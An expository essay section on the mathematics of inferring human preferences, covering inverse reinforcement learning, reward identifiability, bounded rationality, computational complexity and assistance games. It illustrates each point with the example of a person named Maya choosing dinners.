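*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) defines the *alignment dimension* of a set of candidate reward functions as the largest number *d* of pairs of responses for which each of the 2ᵈ possible patterns of preference fits some candidate. It proves that if there is no largest *d*, no finite amount of training data is enough to learn from. A similar count for Maya's thirty evenings is 30 if each evening has its own weight. If we assume nothing about her utility function, the count is 2²⁹, or about 537 million, because the futures form that many separate pairs and we can't infer her preference in one pair from her preferences in the others.

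### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out algorithms for *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which infers a person's reward function from their behaviour and a model of the environment. One attraction is that a reward function is often a much shorter description of behaviour than a policy, a point that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes from their paper. But they pointed out that more than one reward function always fits the behaviour. If every step scores zero, all policies are equally good, so a reward function of zeros fits anything a person does.

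Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain possible after unlimited evidence of various kinds, and when the remaining uncertainty matters. One source of it is *potential shaping*. Give each state s any number Φ(s), and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

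R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose Maya gets 10 points for a cooked dinner and nothing for anything else, and γ is 0.9. Let Φ be 4 when the fridge has vegetables in it and 0 when it doesn't. The new reward function gives her 3.6 points for buying vegetables, takes away 0.4 for each evening she leaves them in the fridge, and gives her only 6 for cooking them. If she shops today and cooks tomorrow, the old total is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the new one is 3.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 9. The totals also match for every other plan that starts with an empty fridge and continues forever, so an observer can't tell from her behaviour whether she enjoys shopping or only wants the dinner.

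This hardly matters for Russell's purposes, because the two reward functions give the same ranking of all futures that share a starting point. They can disagree about futures that start differently. With one dinner to cook, the first favours starting with a full fridge and the second favours an empty one, but Maya never chooses where she starts.

A more serious ambiguity arises when the outcome of an action is uncertain. Suppose a restaurant delivers Maya's food hot half the time and cold half the time. Whether she orders or cooks depends on the average value of an order. If that average is 5, hot food might be worth 10 and cold food 0, or the other way round. As long as deliveries stay this unreliable, both possibilities lead to the same advice. But if the restaurant buys better bags and everything arrives hot, an order is worth either 10 or 0, and the advice could depend on which.

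Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen wherever the consequences of an action change. For every such action, and for any average value, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that value in the new environment. The proof requires rewards that can depend on what happens next, as Maya's do when she cares about the temperature of her food. They also find that most kinds of evidence are enough to compute an optimal policy when the environment stays the same.

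Watching the same person in several environments can remove the ambiguity. If a second restaurant delivers hot food 80% of the time and an order from it is worth 8 on average, then hot food must be worth 10 and cold food 0. The survey of discrete choice and IRL reports a proof from 2022 that if the environments vary enough, the learned reward function is safe to use in a new environment, even if it isn't completely determined. Other people's behaviour is part of the environment too. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that an observer who sees a player respond to only one fixed strategy may be unable to recover the player's reward function.

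This is awkward for an assistant, because a useful assistant changes the results of people's actions. The more it changes them, the less it can rely on choices people made before it arrived.

### Learning from noisy choices

People don't always choose what they like best, so most IRL methods assume some noise. The usual model is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of choosing option *c* is

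P(c) = exp(βU(c)) ÷ the sum of exp(βU(c′)) over all options c′

U(c) is the expected utility of option c, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If a cooked dinner is worth 2 to Maya, a takeaway is worth 1 and β is 1, she cooks with probability e² ÷ (e² + e¹), or about 73%. With β at 0 she picks at random, and with β at 5 she cooks more than 99% of the time.

Noise of this kind makes choices more informative. If Maya always chose the better option, an observer would learn that she prefers cooking but not by how much. If she cooks 73% of the time and the observer knows that β is 1, the difference in value must be 1 point, and if she cooks 88% of the time, it must be 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that Boltzmann-noisy comparisons between all possible stretches of a future, down to single steps, determine the whole reward function, except its values for steps that can't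 happen. Comparisons without noise reveal only an order, which isn't enough for decisions that involve chance, such as Maya's coin toss between her best and worst weeks.

Skalse and colleagues stress that the theorem depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. If Maya cooks 99% of the time, the formula gives a difference of 4.6 points. If she cooks 99.9% of the time, it gives 6.9. An observer would need hundreds of dinners to tell these two rates apart, and a few evenings when she ordered because the oven was broken would change the answer.

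*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers people who plan over many steps with a similar kind of noise. Their behaviour fixes the reward function only up to potential shaping. Econometricians and machine-learning researchers therefore add a convention that selects one of the functions that remain, but nothing in the behaviour favours that function over the others.

### Lee Sedol's losing moves

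In 2016 the program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, a former world champion at Go. Russell uses the match as a real example of the chess player's losing move. Lee played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat, and AlphaGo could sometimes detect this. The natural explanation is still that he wanted to win but couldn't calculate far enough ahead.

Boltzmann rationality doesn't capture this explanation well. In the version that Skalse and colleagues analyse, the chance of a mistake depends on how much value the mistake loses under perfect play, not on how hard it is to spot. A player might avoid losing moves 99% of the time when the punishment comes two moves later, but only half the time when it comes forty moves later. Both mistakes lose the game, so no single β fits both rates. A machine that uses one β, but lets the value of winning vary with the position, will infer that the player doesn't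 mind losing complicated games.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that human errors are systematic. They consider adding a list of known biases to the model, but object that an assistant would draw wrong conclusions from any bias missing from the list. Another proposal is to let the machine learn a person's biases and preferences together, but the same behaviour can then count as evidence for either.

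### Preferences and planning ability

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give this difficulty a mathematical form. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and all their biases. An observer knows the policy π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, and looks for pairs with p(R) = π. Applied to Lee Sedol, at least four kinds of pair fit:

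- He wants to win, and he searches well but not far enough.
- He wants to lose, and he consistently picks moves that are bad for losing.
- He wants nothing, and his moves are a fixed habit.
- He wants to make exactly the moves he makes, at 1 point each, and the result of the game is irrelevant to him.

The first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy. The proof takes one line, since a planner, which maps reward functions to policies, can ignore the reward function and always produce the person's policy. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in all of them.

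The machine also can't guarantee a low loss by choosing a cautious policy. Armstrong and Mindermann show this by applying an earlier result of Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy the machine adopts, some reward function that it can't rule out makes its loss at least half the greatest loss possible for any policy and reward function.

When many explanations are possible, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. Suppose the shortest program for Lee's policy is a million bits long. Every pair that fits the policy needs at least about that many bits, because running the planner on the reward function yields the policy. The "fixed habit" explanation needs only the policy and a short instruction to ignore the reward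 function, so it is about as simple as any explanation can be. The explanation that Lee wants to make exactly the moves he makes is about as short.

The explanation in which he wants to lose causes a different problem. A programmer can get it from the first explanation by putting one minus sign in front of the reward function and another in the planner. That adds a few bits at most, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

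Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is much more complicated than the degenerate ones. A description of a shopper's planner, for example, would have to specify how strongly an irrelevant number influences what the shopper will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They present this as a conjecture, and its support is mostly qualitative. The result about opposites doesn't depend on this conjecture, because even if the true explanation were the simplest, its opposite would be almost as simple.

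The proofs depend on the programming language used to measure an explanation's length. Somebody could design a language in which the right explanation is a single symbol, but they would need to know that explanation first. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which operations such as negating a function are short, which seems fair for any ordinary language.

People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which goals are likely. They hope that a machine with a few such assumptions could infer the rest from data.

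### Does resource rationality supply the missing assumption?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the machine should assume *resource rationality*, meaning that people make good use of limited time, memory and computation. They write that this "may avoid" the problem. How far it does so depends on which wrong explanations one wants to exclude.

It rules out the explanation that Lee wanted to lose, because spending hours working out which moves would lose the game and then avoiding them would be a terrible use of his effort. If thinking takes effort, it also rules out the explanation that he was only following a fixed habit, because he thought hard, and someone who cares about nothing has no reason to think at all.

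The explanation that he wants exactly the moves he makes is harder to rule out, because it counts every move as a complete success. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges, and a degenerate utility function gives the value 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases. Resource rationality restricts how people pursue their goals, so by itself it doesn't exclude a strange goal. The machine also needs an assumption about goals, for instance that a Go player's reward depends only on who wins. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would count being intractable to compute against a utility function, but the shopper's is very easy to compute because it only lists twelve purchases.

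The effort of thinking creates another ambiguity. If Maya orders a takeaway most evenings, she may like takeaways better. Or she may prefer home cooking by 1 point but lose 1.5 points to the effort of planning a meal. An assistant that could plan the meal for her should offer to do so in the second case and leave her alone in the first, but her past orders don't show which case it is. One way to find out is to give her a meal plan and see whether she cooks the meal, which amounts to observing her in a new environment.

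Armstrong and Mindermann had considered this approach and doubted it for two reasons. They think it would be extremely difficult in practice to work out which biases are good uses of limited computation. They also think the approach requires treating human goals as roughly the same as evolution's, which they reject. This second doubt applies to a version of the theory in which a bias counts as rational because it served our ancestors well, but not to the more modest assumption that Lee used his thinking time to try to win.

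A weaker assumption is that people's choices fall short of the best option by no more than a known amount. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses this assumption to combine evidence from several imperfect people. Suppose two flatmates have the same tastes. One cooks, and the observer assumes that her choice is at most 1 point worse than the best option, so cooking can be worse than a takeaway by no more than 1 point. The other orders a takeaway, and the observer assumes that this choice is at most 0.5 points worse than the best option, so cooking can be better by no more than 0.5. Together, the two choices put cooking's score minus the takeaway's between −1 and 0.5, a narrower range than either gives alone. But if cooking is actually better by 2 points and the second flatmate made a bad choice, the assumed limit rules out the true difference, and observing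 more meals won't correct the error.

Resource rationality is therefore a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary, and their theorem still holds. The assumption is reasonable, and researchers can test parts of it by giving people a known goal, such as a cash prize, and checking whether they make the predicted errors. This test also assumes that the participants want the money.

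### The cost of the calculation

Once a machine has settled on its assumptions, it usually has to work out what the person would do if each candidate reward function were the right one, which is a planning problem. This is manageable in small environments. Ng and Russell showed that the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal are the solutions to a set of linear inequalities, and a computer can find such a reward function in polynomial time if it can list all the states.

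In larger environments, IRL is hard because planning is hard. Boltzmann rationality adds a sum over every option, and if the options are Maya's thirty-evening futures, the sum has a billion terms. When her utility is additively separable, the sum factors into thirty sums of two terms each.

Human limits can reduce the computation needed for inference. The machine has to plan perfectly to predict a perfect planner, but it has to search only three steps ahead to predict someone who looks three steps ahead. With two actions per step, it searches 8 sequences instead of the roughly one billion needed for thirty steps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that assuming limited resources can speed up the inference of goals.

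Other proofs concern choices from menus, with no planning involved. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, begin with a person whose choices are consistent and known for every possible menu. That person's ordering is easy to find. Their choice from the full list of options ranks first, their choice from the remaining options ranks second, and so on. With *n* options, this takes at most *n* rounds.

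No single ordering can explain inconsistent choices, so the observer might suppose that a person has several moods, each with its own ordering, and look for the smallest number of moods that explains every choice. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that deciding whether a given number of moods is enough is NP-complete when the record covers an arbitrary collection of menus.

Russell's map-colouring problem shows why it can be hard to find the fewest orderings that explain someone's choices. Suppose a traveller receives one menu for each country in Europe, listing that country and its neighbours, and always picks the country the menu is for. She picks France over Belgium from the French menu and Belgium over France from the Belgian one, so these two choices need different orderings. Choices for countries that don't share a border can use the same ordering. She therefore needs as many orderings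 as a map of these countries needs colours when neighbours must have different ones. France, Belgium, Germany and Luxembourg all border one another, so these four choices alone require four orderings. Deciding whether three colours are enough for an arbitrary map is NP-complete. The proof by Apesteguia and Ballester uses an equivalent puzzle about dividing a network into groups whose members are all connected to one another.

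Demuynck (2011), in *The computational complexity of rationalizing boundedly rational choice behavior*, proved that the problem is NP-complete even when it only asks whether two orderings are enough. It can therefore be hard for a machine to work out whether a health-conscious mood and a bored one explain Maya's choices. The machine could use a separate ordering for each choice instead of looking for the smallest number. That would fit any record, but it would not help predict what she will choose next.

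Psychologists have studied how people infer each other's goals from their actions. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe model this as *Bayesian inverse planning*, in which the observer assumes that others plan approximately rationally and uses Bayes' rule to reason backwards from actions to goals. Suppose Maya is equally likely to cook or order food. She takes out an onion with probability 80% if she means to cook and 10% if she means to order. If she takes out an onion, the probability that she means to cook is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%.

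This takes one line for two goals and one action, but *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues, 2014) treats the general problem as NP-hard. People nevertheless read each other's goals in moments. The paper explains this speed by *fixed-parameter tractability*, which means that the running time grows explosively only with a particular feature of the problem. If that feature is small in everyday situations, the inference can be fast even when everything else is large. *Intentional communication* proposes the same strategy for explaining how people grasp what others mean. Researchers build a model, find constraints that make it tractable, and treat those constraints as possible explanations of human speed.

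The number of goals is one such feature. Five goals that a person may or may not have give 32 combinations, and thirty give about a billion. But even two goals can be hard to tell apart if predicting what each would lead to is a hard planning problem. Success at inferring everyday goals is also weak evidence that a ranking of whole lives can be inferred. Someone watching Maya in the kitchen has only a handful of likely goals to consider, but a machine trying to infer her ranking of complete futures can't assume that the list is short.

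### Agreement on many objectives

Some limits remain even if everyone can calculate without effort. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Aran Nayebi (2026) studies how much people and machines must communicate before they agree. The model has N participants and M objectives. Each objective gives every state of the world a score between 0 and 1, and each participant begins with their own probabilities for the states. They exchange messages until, for each objective, any two participants' estimates of the average score differ by at most ε, with a probability above 1 − δ.

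Nayebi proves that in the worst case they need to exchange at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. The bound holds for perfectly rational participants with unlimited computing power, whatever method of communication they use. With two participants, a thousand objectives and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 27,000 bits, up to a constant factor. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the figure, and doubling the number of participants quadruples it. Extra precision is cheap, since a tolerance of 0.0001 costs only twice as much as one of 0.01.

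Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable and recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives. But the bound grows in proportion to M, the number of objectives, so it is exponential only if M is. In the worst case, participants also have to settle each objective separately. No brain could store exponentially many unrelated objectives, for the same reason it couldn't store an arbitrary ordering of futures. If one compact rule generates all of Maya's judgements, a machine may be able to learn the rule instead of agreeing with her on each judgement. Nayebi's theorem is stronger evidence about a large population whose members disagree about many separate things than about one person.

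A stricter bound applies to a class of methods in which each message shifts beliefs only gradually and the participants first reach shared probabilities. These methods need at least on the order of M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, where D is the number of states and ν measures how far apart the participants' initial probabilities are. This bound is more worrying because D can be enormous even with only one objective. If the states are Maya's 2³⁰ futures and ν is 0.1, two participants need hundreds of millions of bits.

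Participants with limited computing power may fare much worse. Nayebi gives a method by which they eventually agree, but the upper bound on its running time is exponential in D. In one example, with two participants, a single objective and very loose tolerances, the bound is more steps than there are atoms in the universe. A better method might take far less time. For methods that rely on random sampling, Nayebi also proves an exponential lower bound, using a case where the participants' beliefs differ only about something extremely improbable.

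*Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) derives another minimum, which depends on how many more situations a machine can distinguish than a person. Nobody can calculate it yet, because researchers don't know how to estimate how many situations a real person or system can distinguish.

The term with D in Nayebi's stricter bound disappears when ν is zero, meaning the participants start with the same probabilities. Assistance games build in that assumption, since the human and the robot both know the distribution from which θ is drawn.

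## Proofs about assistance games

A robot in an assistance game has to learn what a person wants while helping her. It can't finish learning before it starts to plan, because its actions affect what it learns, and the person may choose her actions partly to inform it.

Suppose Maya wants one of ten dinners, and the robot considers all ten equally likely. The preference parameter θ is the dinner she wants. At each step, Maya chooses one of five actions, such as taking out an onion or filling a pan, and the robot chooses one of its own five. The kitchen has a hundred possible states, which differ in what is chopped, boiled or still in the fridge.

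### One planner for two players

Maya and the robot have different information, as the two robots in the tiling puzzle did. Planning for such teams is NEXP-complete in general, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced the assistance game to a POMDP. They used a 2013 construction by Nayyar and colleagues, in which an imaginary *coordinator* plans for both players. The coordinator sees only what both players can see, which here means the state of the kitchen and all past actions, but not which dinner Maya wants.

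In a general team problem, the coordinator has to keep track of everything each player may have observed privately. If each player gets one of two private signals at every step, each has about a million possible histories after twenty steps, or a trillion pairs between them. But Maya's only private information is which dinner she wants, and that never changes. The coordinator therefore faces an ordinary POMDP with |S| × |Θ| hidden states, or 100 × 10 = 1,000 in this kitchen, however long the game lasts. For every pair of policies in the original game, some policy in the POMDP earns the same total reward. The robot can therefore play optimally if it remembers only the current state and its belief about θ.

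The drawback is that the coordinator has to choose from a very large number of actions. It doesn't know what Maya wants, so it can't just tell her what to do. Instead, it gives her a *decision rule*, which is a table with one entry for each dinner, such as "if you want soup, take out an onion" or "if you want pancakes, fill the jug". With ten entries and five options for each, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 rules. The coordinator also picks one of five actions for the robot, so it has 48,828,125 options at every step.

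A decision rule affects both the cooking and what the robot learns. If a rule assigns each of Maya's five actions to two dinners, her first action leaves the robot with two candidates, and her second can show which one she wants. But such a rule might have her take out an onion when she wants pancakes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the reduction's limits. POMDPs are themselves hard to solve, as the earlier proofs about planning showed. Using the coordinator also requires somebody to program both players, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". If two pairs of policies are equally good, Maya and the robot still have to settle on the same pair, since an onion might mean soup under one and curry under the other.

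### Giving up a little reward to teach

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people act as they would if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small game to prove that acting this way can teach a robot poorly.

A person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

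Suppose a person values a paperclip at 0.49 points and a staple at 0.51. Acting alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 points. A robot that assumes she chooses as she would alone learns only that staples are worth more than paperclips. Its average estimate for a paperclip becomes 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 points. If she instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50 points. Her own items are then worth 0.02 points less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 points more.

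In the best pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55, and the robot interprets her choice accordingly. Someone acting alone would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5. A person's behaviour therefore means something different when they have an assistant, and a machine that has learned to interpret people acting alone may misread them once they start teaching it.

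### Choosing for each dinner separately

The coordinator has to compare whole decision rules because their entries affect one another. If Maya takes out an onion for both soup and curry, the robot can't tell which she wants, so the best entry for soup depends on the entry for curry. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) avoids this dependence by fixing the robot's plan first.

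A plan here specifies the robot's next action and how it will continue after each thing Maya might do. Once the plan is fixed, if Maya wants soup, she only has to compare her five actions and take the best, regardless of what she would have done if she had wanted curry. For each plan and each state of the kitchen, the planner therefore makes ten separate comparisons of five actions, or 50 evaluations, instead of considering the 9,765,625 rules.

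As a formula, the value of a plan in state s, where s includes the dinner Maya wants, is

V(s, plan) = R(s) + γ × max over aᴴ of [the average of V(s′, the rest of the plan after aᴴ)]

The average is over the states s′ that might come next. This is Bellman's recursion with Maya's best response built into the evaluation of the robot's plan. Malik and colleagues prove that this recursion still finds an optimal policy and reduces the time and memory for each step of planning by a factor on the order of the number of decision rules, |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ|.

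The shortcut works only because Maya knows θ. If she couldn't tell whether she wanted soup or curry, she would have to choose one action for both cases, and the planner could no longer treat them separately. The shortcut also assumes she knows the robot's plan and can work out her best response to it.

The number of plans is still a problem. If nothing in the kitchen happens by chance, the robot has 5 × 5⁵ = 15,625 plans for two moves, compared with about 10⁴⁶ for the coordinator. For three moves, the robot has about 5 × 10²¹. Planning algorithms reduce the number by discarding plans that are never best, but optimal strategies for assistance games still take too much computation to find while a robot is working, according to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026).

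### When the person makes mistakes

Malik and colleagues also give a version for people who don't always choose their best action. It replaces the maximum in the formula with an average over all of Maya's actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one. Suppose Maya wants soup, which is worth 1 point, and that, given the robot's plan, filling the pan always leads to soup and taking out bread leads to soup half the time. The plan is worth 1 if she always fills the pan, and 0.95 if she takes out bread instead one time in ten.

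The robot also has to infer more cautiously. If Maya never slips, taking out bread proves that she doesn't want soup, but if she sometimes slips, it only makes soup less likely. The resulting policy is guaranteed to be the best one only if her mistakes follow the assumed pattern.

The method allows many such patterns, including Boltzmann rationality. But it requires Maya's choice probabilities to depend on the true values of her actions, so it doesn't capture mistakes like Lee Sedol's. Russell compares the assumption of a rational human to an engineer's assumption that a beam is perfectly rigid, and thinks the rationality assumption is probably much worse. He expects the main insights to hold despite some randomness in people's behaviour, but says it is far from clear what happens with the other complexities of real people.

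### Goals that one action can reveal

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found a class of assistance games that are much easier to solve. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing four blocks to build one of two shapes. After two moves, there is a tower two blocks high. If the person wants the taller shape, she can put the third block on top or at the side, because the robot can then fill the other position. If she wants the lower shape, she has to put the block at the side.

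Suppose the robot starts out 75% sure that she wants the tall shape, but she actually wants the low one and puts her block at the side. A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would also put the block there half the time. Its probability for the low shape rises from 25% to only 40%, so it finishes the tall one. If she had put the block on top, it would still have finished the tall shape. She can't get the shape she wants, however rational the robot assumes she is.

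A robot can do better by assuming that the person it is helping anticipates its reasoning. If she wants the tall shape, she has a reason to put the block on top, because that leaves no doubt, so the robot can infer from a block at the side that she must want the low shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for their class of games, one round of such reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies for the whole game. In that round, the person responds to a robot that treats her as if she were alone, and the robot responds to that person.

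This works less well if the person isn't thinking about the robot. Suppose she wants the tall shape 75% of the time, and in those cases puts her block at the side half the time. The second robot then builds the wrong shape in 37.5% of games, while the first, which always builds the tall shape, is wrong in 25%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to this sort of objection that their robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control over the result.

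Maya's kitchen is outside this class because a single choice among five actions can't distinguish ten dinners. If θ were a ranking of whole futures, no short list of actions would be enough to identify it.

### Learning over many rounds

Stuart Russell also co-wrote the most recent of these papers, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026). It studies a human and an assistant who play a short game repeatedly. In each round, Maya sees which dinner she wants that day and takes one action. The robot sees her action and responds with one of its own, and then both receive a reward between 0 and 1. She may want a different dinner each round.

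A policy for Maya assigns an action to each of ten dinners, and a policy for the robot assigns a response to each of her five actions. There are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵ = 5¹⁵ pairs of policies, or about 3 × 10¹⁰. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms that avoid searching all these pairs and run in time polynomial in the number of rounds, preferences and actions. Over time, the players earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have earned.

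The shortfall, or *regret*, is 63% of the best pair's total minus what the players earned. Over T rounds, total regret grows roughly like T^(3/4), so the average per round shrinks like 1/T^(1/4). With some coordination before the game starts, the total grows like T^(1/2) instead. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average after 10,000 rounds would be 0.1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

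However, with five actions each and the unstated constant set to 1, the first bound gives an average below 1 point a round, which is the maximum possible score, only after about 250 billion rounds. The second does so after about 90 million rounds, or about 250,000 years at one dinner a day. Real performance could be much better, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that their bounds may depend too heavily on the number of actions.

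### Where the 63% comes from

A policy for the robot is a list of five pairs, chosen from 25 possible ones. Each pair matches one of Maya's actions with a response, such as "if she fills the big pot, chop onions". Maya knows what she wants, so she can pick the pair on the list that best suits her dinner. The planner therefore only has to choose the list, for the same reason that Malik and colleagues could drop the decision rules.

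Suppose filling the pot and chopping onions works for soup, stew, curry and chilli, while heating the pan and boiling rice works for curry, chilli and fried rice. On its own, the second pair works for three of the ten dinners, but adding it to a list that already has the first pair helps only with fried rice. This is an example of *submodularity*, which means that adding an item to a list never helps more than adding it to a shorter version of that list.

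The robot in this game can choose any response to each of Maya's actions. The drone surveying gorilla nests had less freedom, because where it could go next depended on where it was, so diminishing returns weren't enough to help it. To find a good list, the planner first solves an easier problem in which each of the 25 pairs has a weight. The weights for each of Maya's actions add up to 1, and a dinner counts as fully served if the weights of the pairs that suit it add up to at least 1. A computer can find good weights in polynomial time. The planner then draws a list at random, using the weights as probabilities.

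The random draw loses some of the value. Suppose that, for each of Maya's actions, exactly one of the robot's five responses leads to soup, and every weight is 1/5. The five suitable weights add up to 1, so soup is certain in the easier problem. But if the draws are independent, a random list has no suitable pair with probability (4/5)⁵, or about 33%, so Maya can get soup only about 67% of the time. With more actions and smaller weights, this figure falls towards 1 − 1/e.

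If the human and the robot had five actions each, a computer could check all 3,125 of the robot's policies. With fifty actions each, there would be about 10⁸⁵ policies but only 2,500 weights.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP. RP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a fast randomised algorithm never says yes wrongly and has a reasonable chance of saying yes when that is the right answer. The proof uses games in which Maya's action is only a signal. Suppose the robot can lay out any of fifty sets of ingredients, each suitable for certain dinners, and Maya has five signals. She can call for at most five different sets, so the best policy picks the five that cover the most dinners. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where some selection of the allowed number of sets covers every dinner from cases where none covers much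 more than 63% of them. A learning algorithm that reliably beat 63% would distinguish these cases.

This is a worst-case result, like Camara's. If Maya had a separate signal for each of the robot's actions, and signalling carried no penalty, she could always get the response she wanted.

### Who does the work

Maya runs the planner in these algorithms. In every round, she uses all her past preferences to compute policies for both players, then follows her own. Nobody tells the robot its policy, so it runs a separate copy of a standard learning algorithm for each of her five actions, trying different responses and favouring those that have recently worked well. The robot needs time to adjust whenever her policy changes, so Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give her a planner that rarely switches policies.

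The faster T^(1/2) version relies on a code that she and the robot agree on in advance. When her plan changes, she performs a secret sequence of actions to alert the robot and then spells out its new policy. With a million rounds in total, the sequence is 18 actions long and the policy takes another five, so for 23 rounds her actions have nothing to do with dinner.

This division of labour is odd if the purpose is to help someone with limited time and computing power. The robot also sees the reward after every round, whereas its policy in the 2016 game depends only on states and actions. An assistant in a real kitchen would need some way to find out how good each dinner was.

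Maya's preferences can vary from round to round, but their sequence has to be fixed before the game begins. If an opponent could choose her next preference after seeing how the two had played so far, any pair of learners in some games with five human actions would fall short of the best fixed pair by at least a third of a point per round on average. Real preferences also depend on earlier events, though no opponent chooses them to make the learners do badly. If Maya wants a takeaway because she cooked yesterday, the sequence wasn't fixed in advance.

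Each round is also a single exchange with no lasting consequences, so the theorem doesn't cover plans with many steps. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave longer interactions with a fixed preference as an open problem.

### Too many preferences to list

An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of possible preferences is fast when there are ten dinners. But the reward function with 400 weights had 10⁴⁰⁰ candidates, and no computer could process each of them even once or store a belief that assigns each a separate probability. The 2016 reduction has the same weakness, because the number of hidden states grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

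A robot can sometimes avoid the full list. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once it has no more chances to learn, it should maximize the average of the reward functions it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. If rewards are weighted sums of 400 features, this average consists of 400 numbers, which the robot still has to calculate from what it has seen.

*A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, by Fern and Tadepalli, gives a more encouraging result. In its model, the person accepts the assistant's action when it helps and can easily ignore it otherwise. The paper proves that a simple, short-sighted policy falls short of an assistant that knows the goal by at most the entropy of the initial goal distribution. That entropy is about 3.3 bits for ten equally likely dinners and only 1,329 bits for 10⁴⁰⁰ equally likely reward functions. The proof depends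 on mistakes being harmless, so it wouldn't cover a robot that might do harm, such as cooking the cat. The bound also limits only the loss from the assistant's mistakes, not the computation needed to choose its actions, and some problems in the model are still PSPACE-complete.

All these games also assume that somebody has written down the reward function except for the value of θ. For each of the ten dinners, the planner knows how much a Maya who wanted it would value every outcome. As with the 400 weights, more evidence won't help if none of the listed possibilities describes her. Russell imagines a robot that is certain a person values paperclips at between 25 and 75 cents each, when the true value is 12 cents. The robot will eventually become sure the value is 25 cents, and then it will stop asking.

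His remedy is to give some probability to every logically possible preference, including ones that depend on features nobody has thought of. In 2019, he knew of no working robot that did this. A longer list of candidates is more likely to include what Maya wants, but it makes these algorithms slower, so a designer can't easily guard against omissions and still get a fast exact solution.

### The best a given machine can do

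Russell proposes a theorem about a machine whose components and way of learning are specified. It would show that the machine is very likely to do almost as much good for people as any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could. The result can't be certain, because a learning machine may meet freak evidence, such as a fair roulette wheel landing on zero forty times in a row. Russell doesn't expect anyone to prove that a machine will behave optimally for people, since even perfect play at Go, which is simpler than the real world, is probably beyond any machine that could exist.

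The standard comes from work that he did in the 1990s. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, objected that a perfectly rational agent has to choose the best action at every moment, although finding it takes time. A chess program might always identify the right move but need 10⁵⁰ times too long. They proposed looking for the best program instead of the best actions. A *bounded-optimal* program for a machine M is

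the program l, among all those that M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

V is the average utility of the outcomes when M runs the program in the environments E, including anything that goes wrong while it is still calculating. A computer with eight megabytes of memory has 2 to the power 67,108,864 possible programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results at tournament chess. Some program therefore always meets the definition, although nobody knows which one does for chess.

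Russell and Subramanian could construct bounded-optimal programs only for much simpler tasks, such as sorting mail before the next letter arrives. Suppose a machine has three methods, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a deadline of six seconds, the bounded-optimal program uses the five-second method. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first ten seconds, the five-second method still does better than the more accurate seven-second one, with an average score of 0.25 compared with 0.21.

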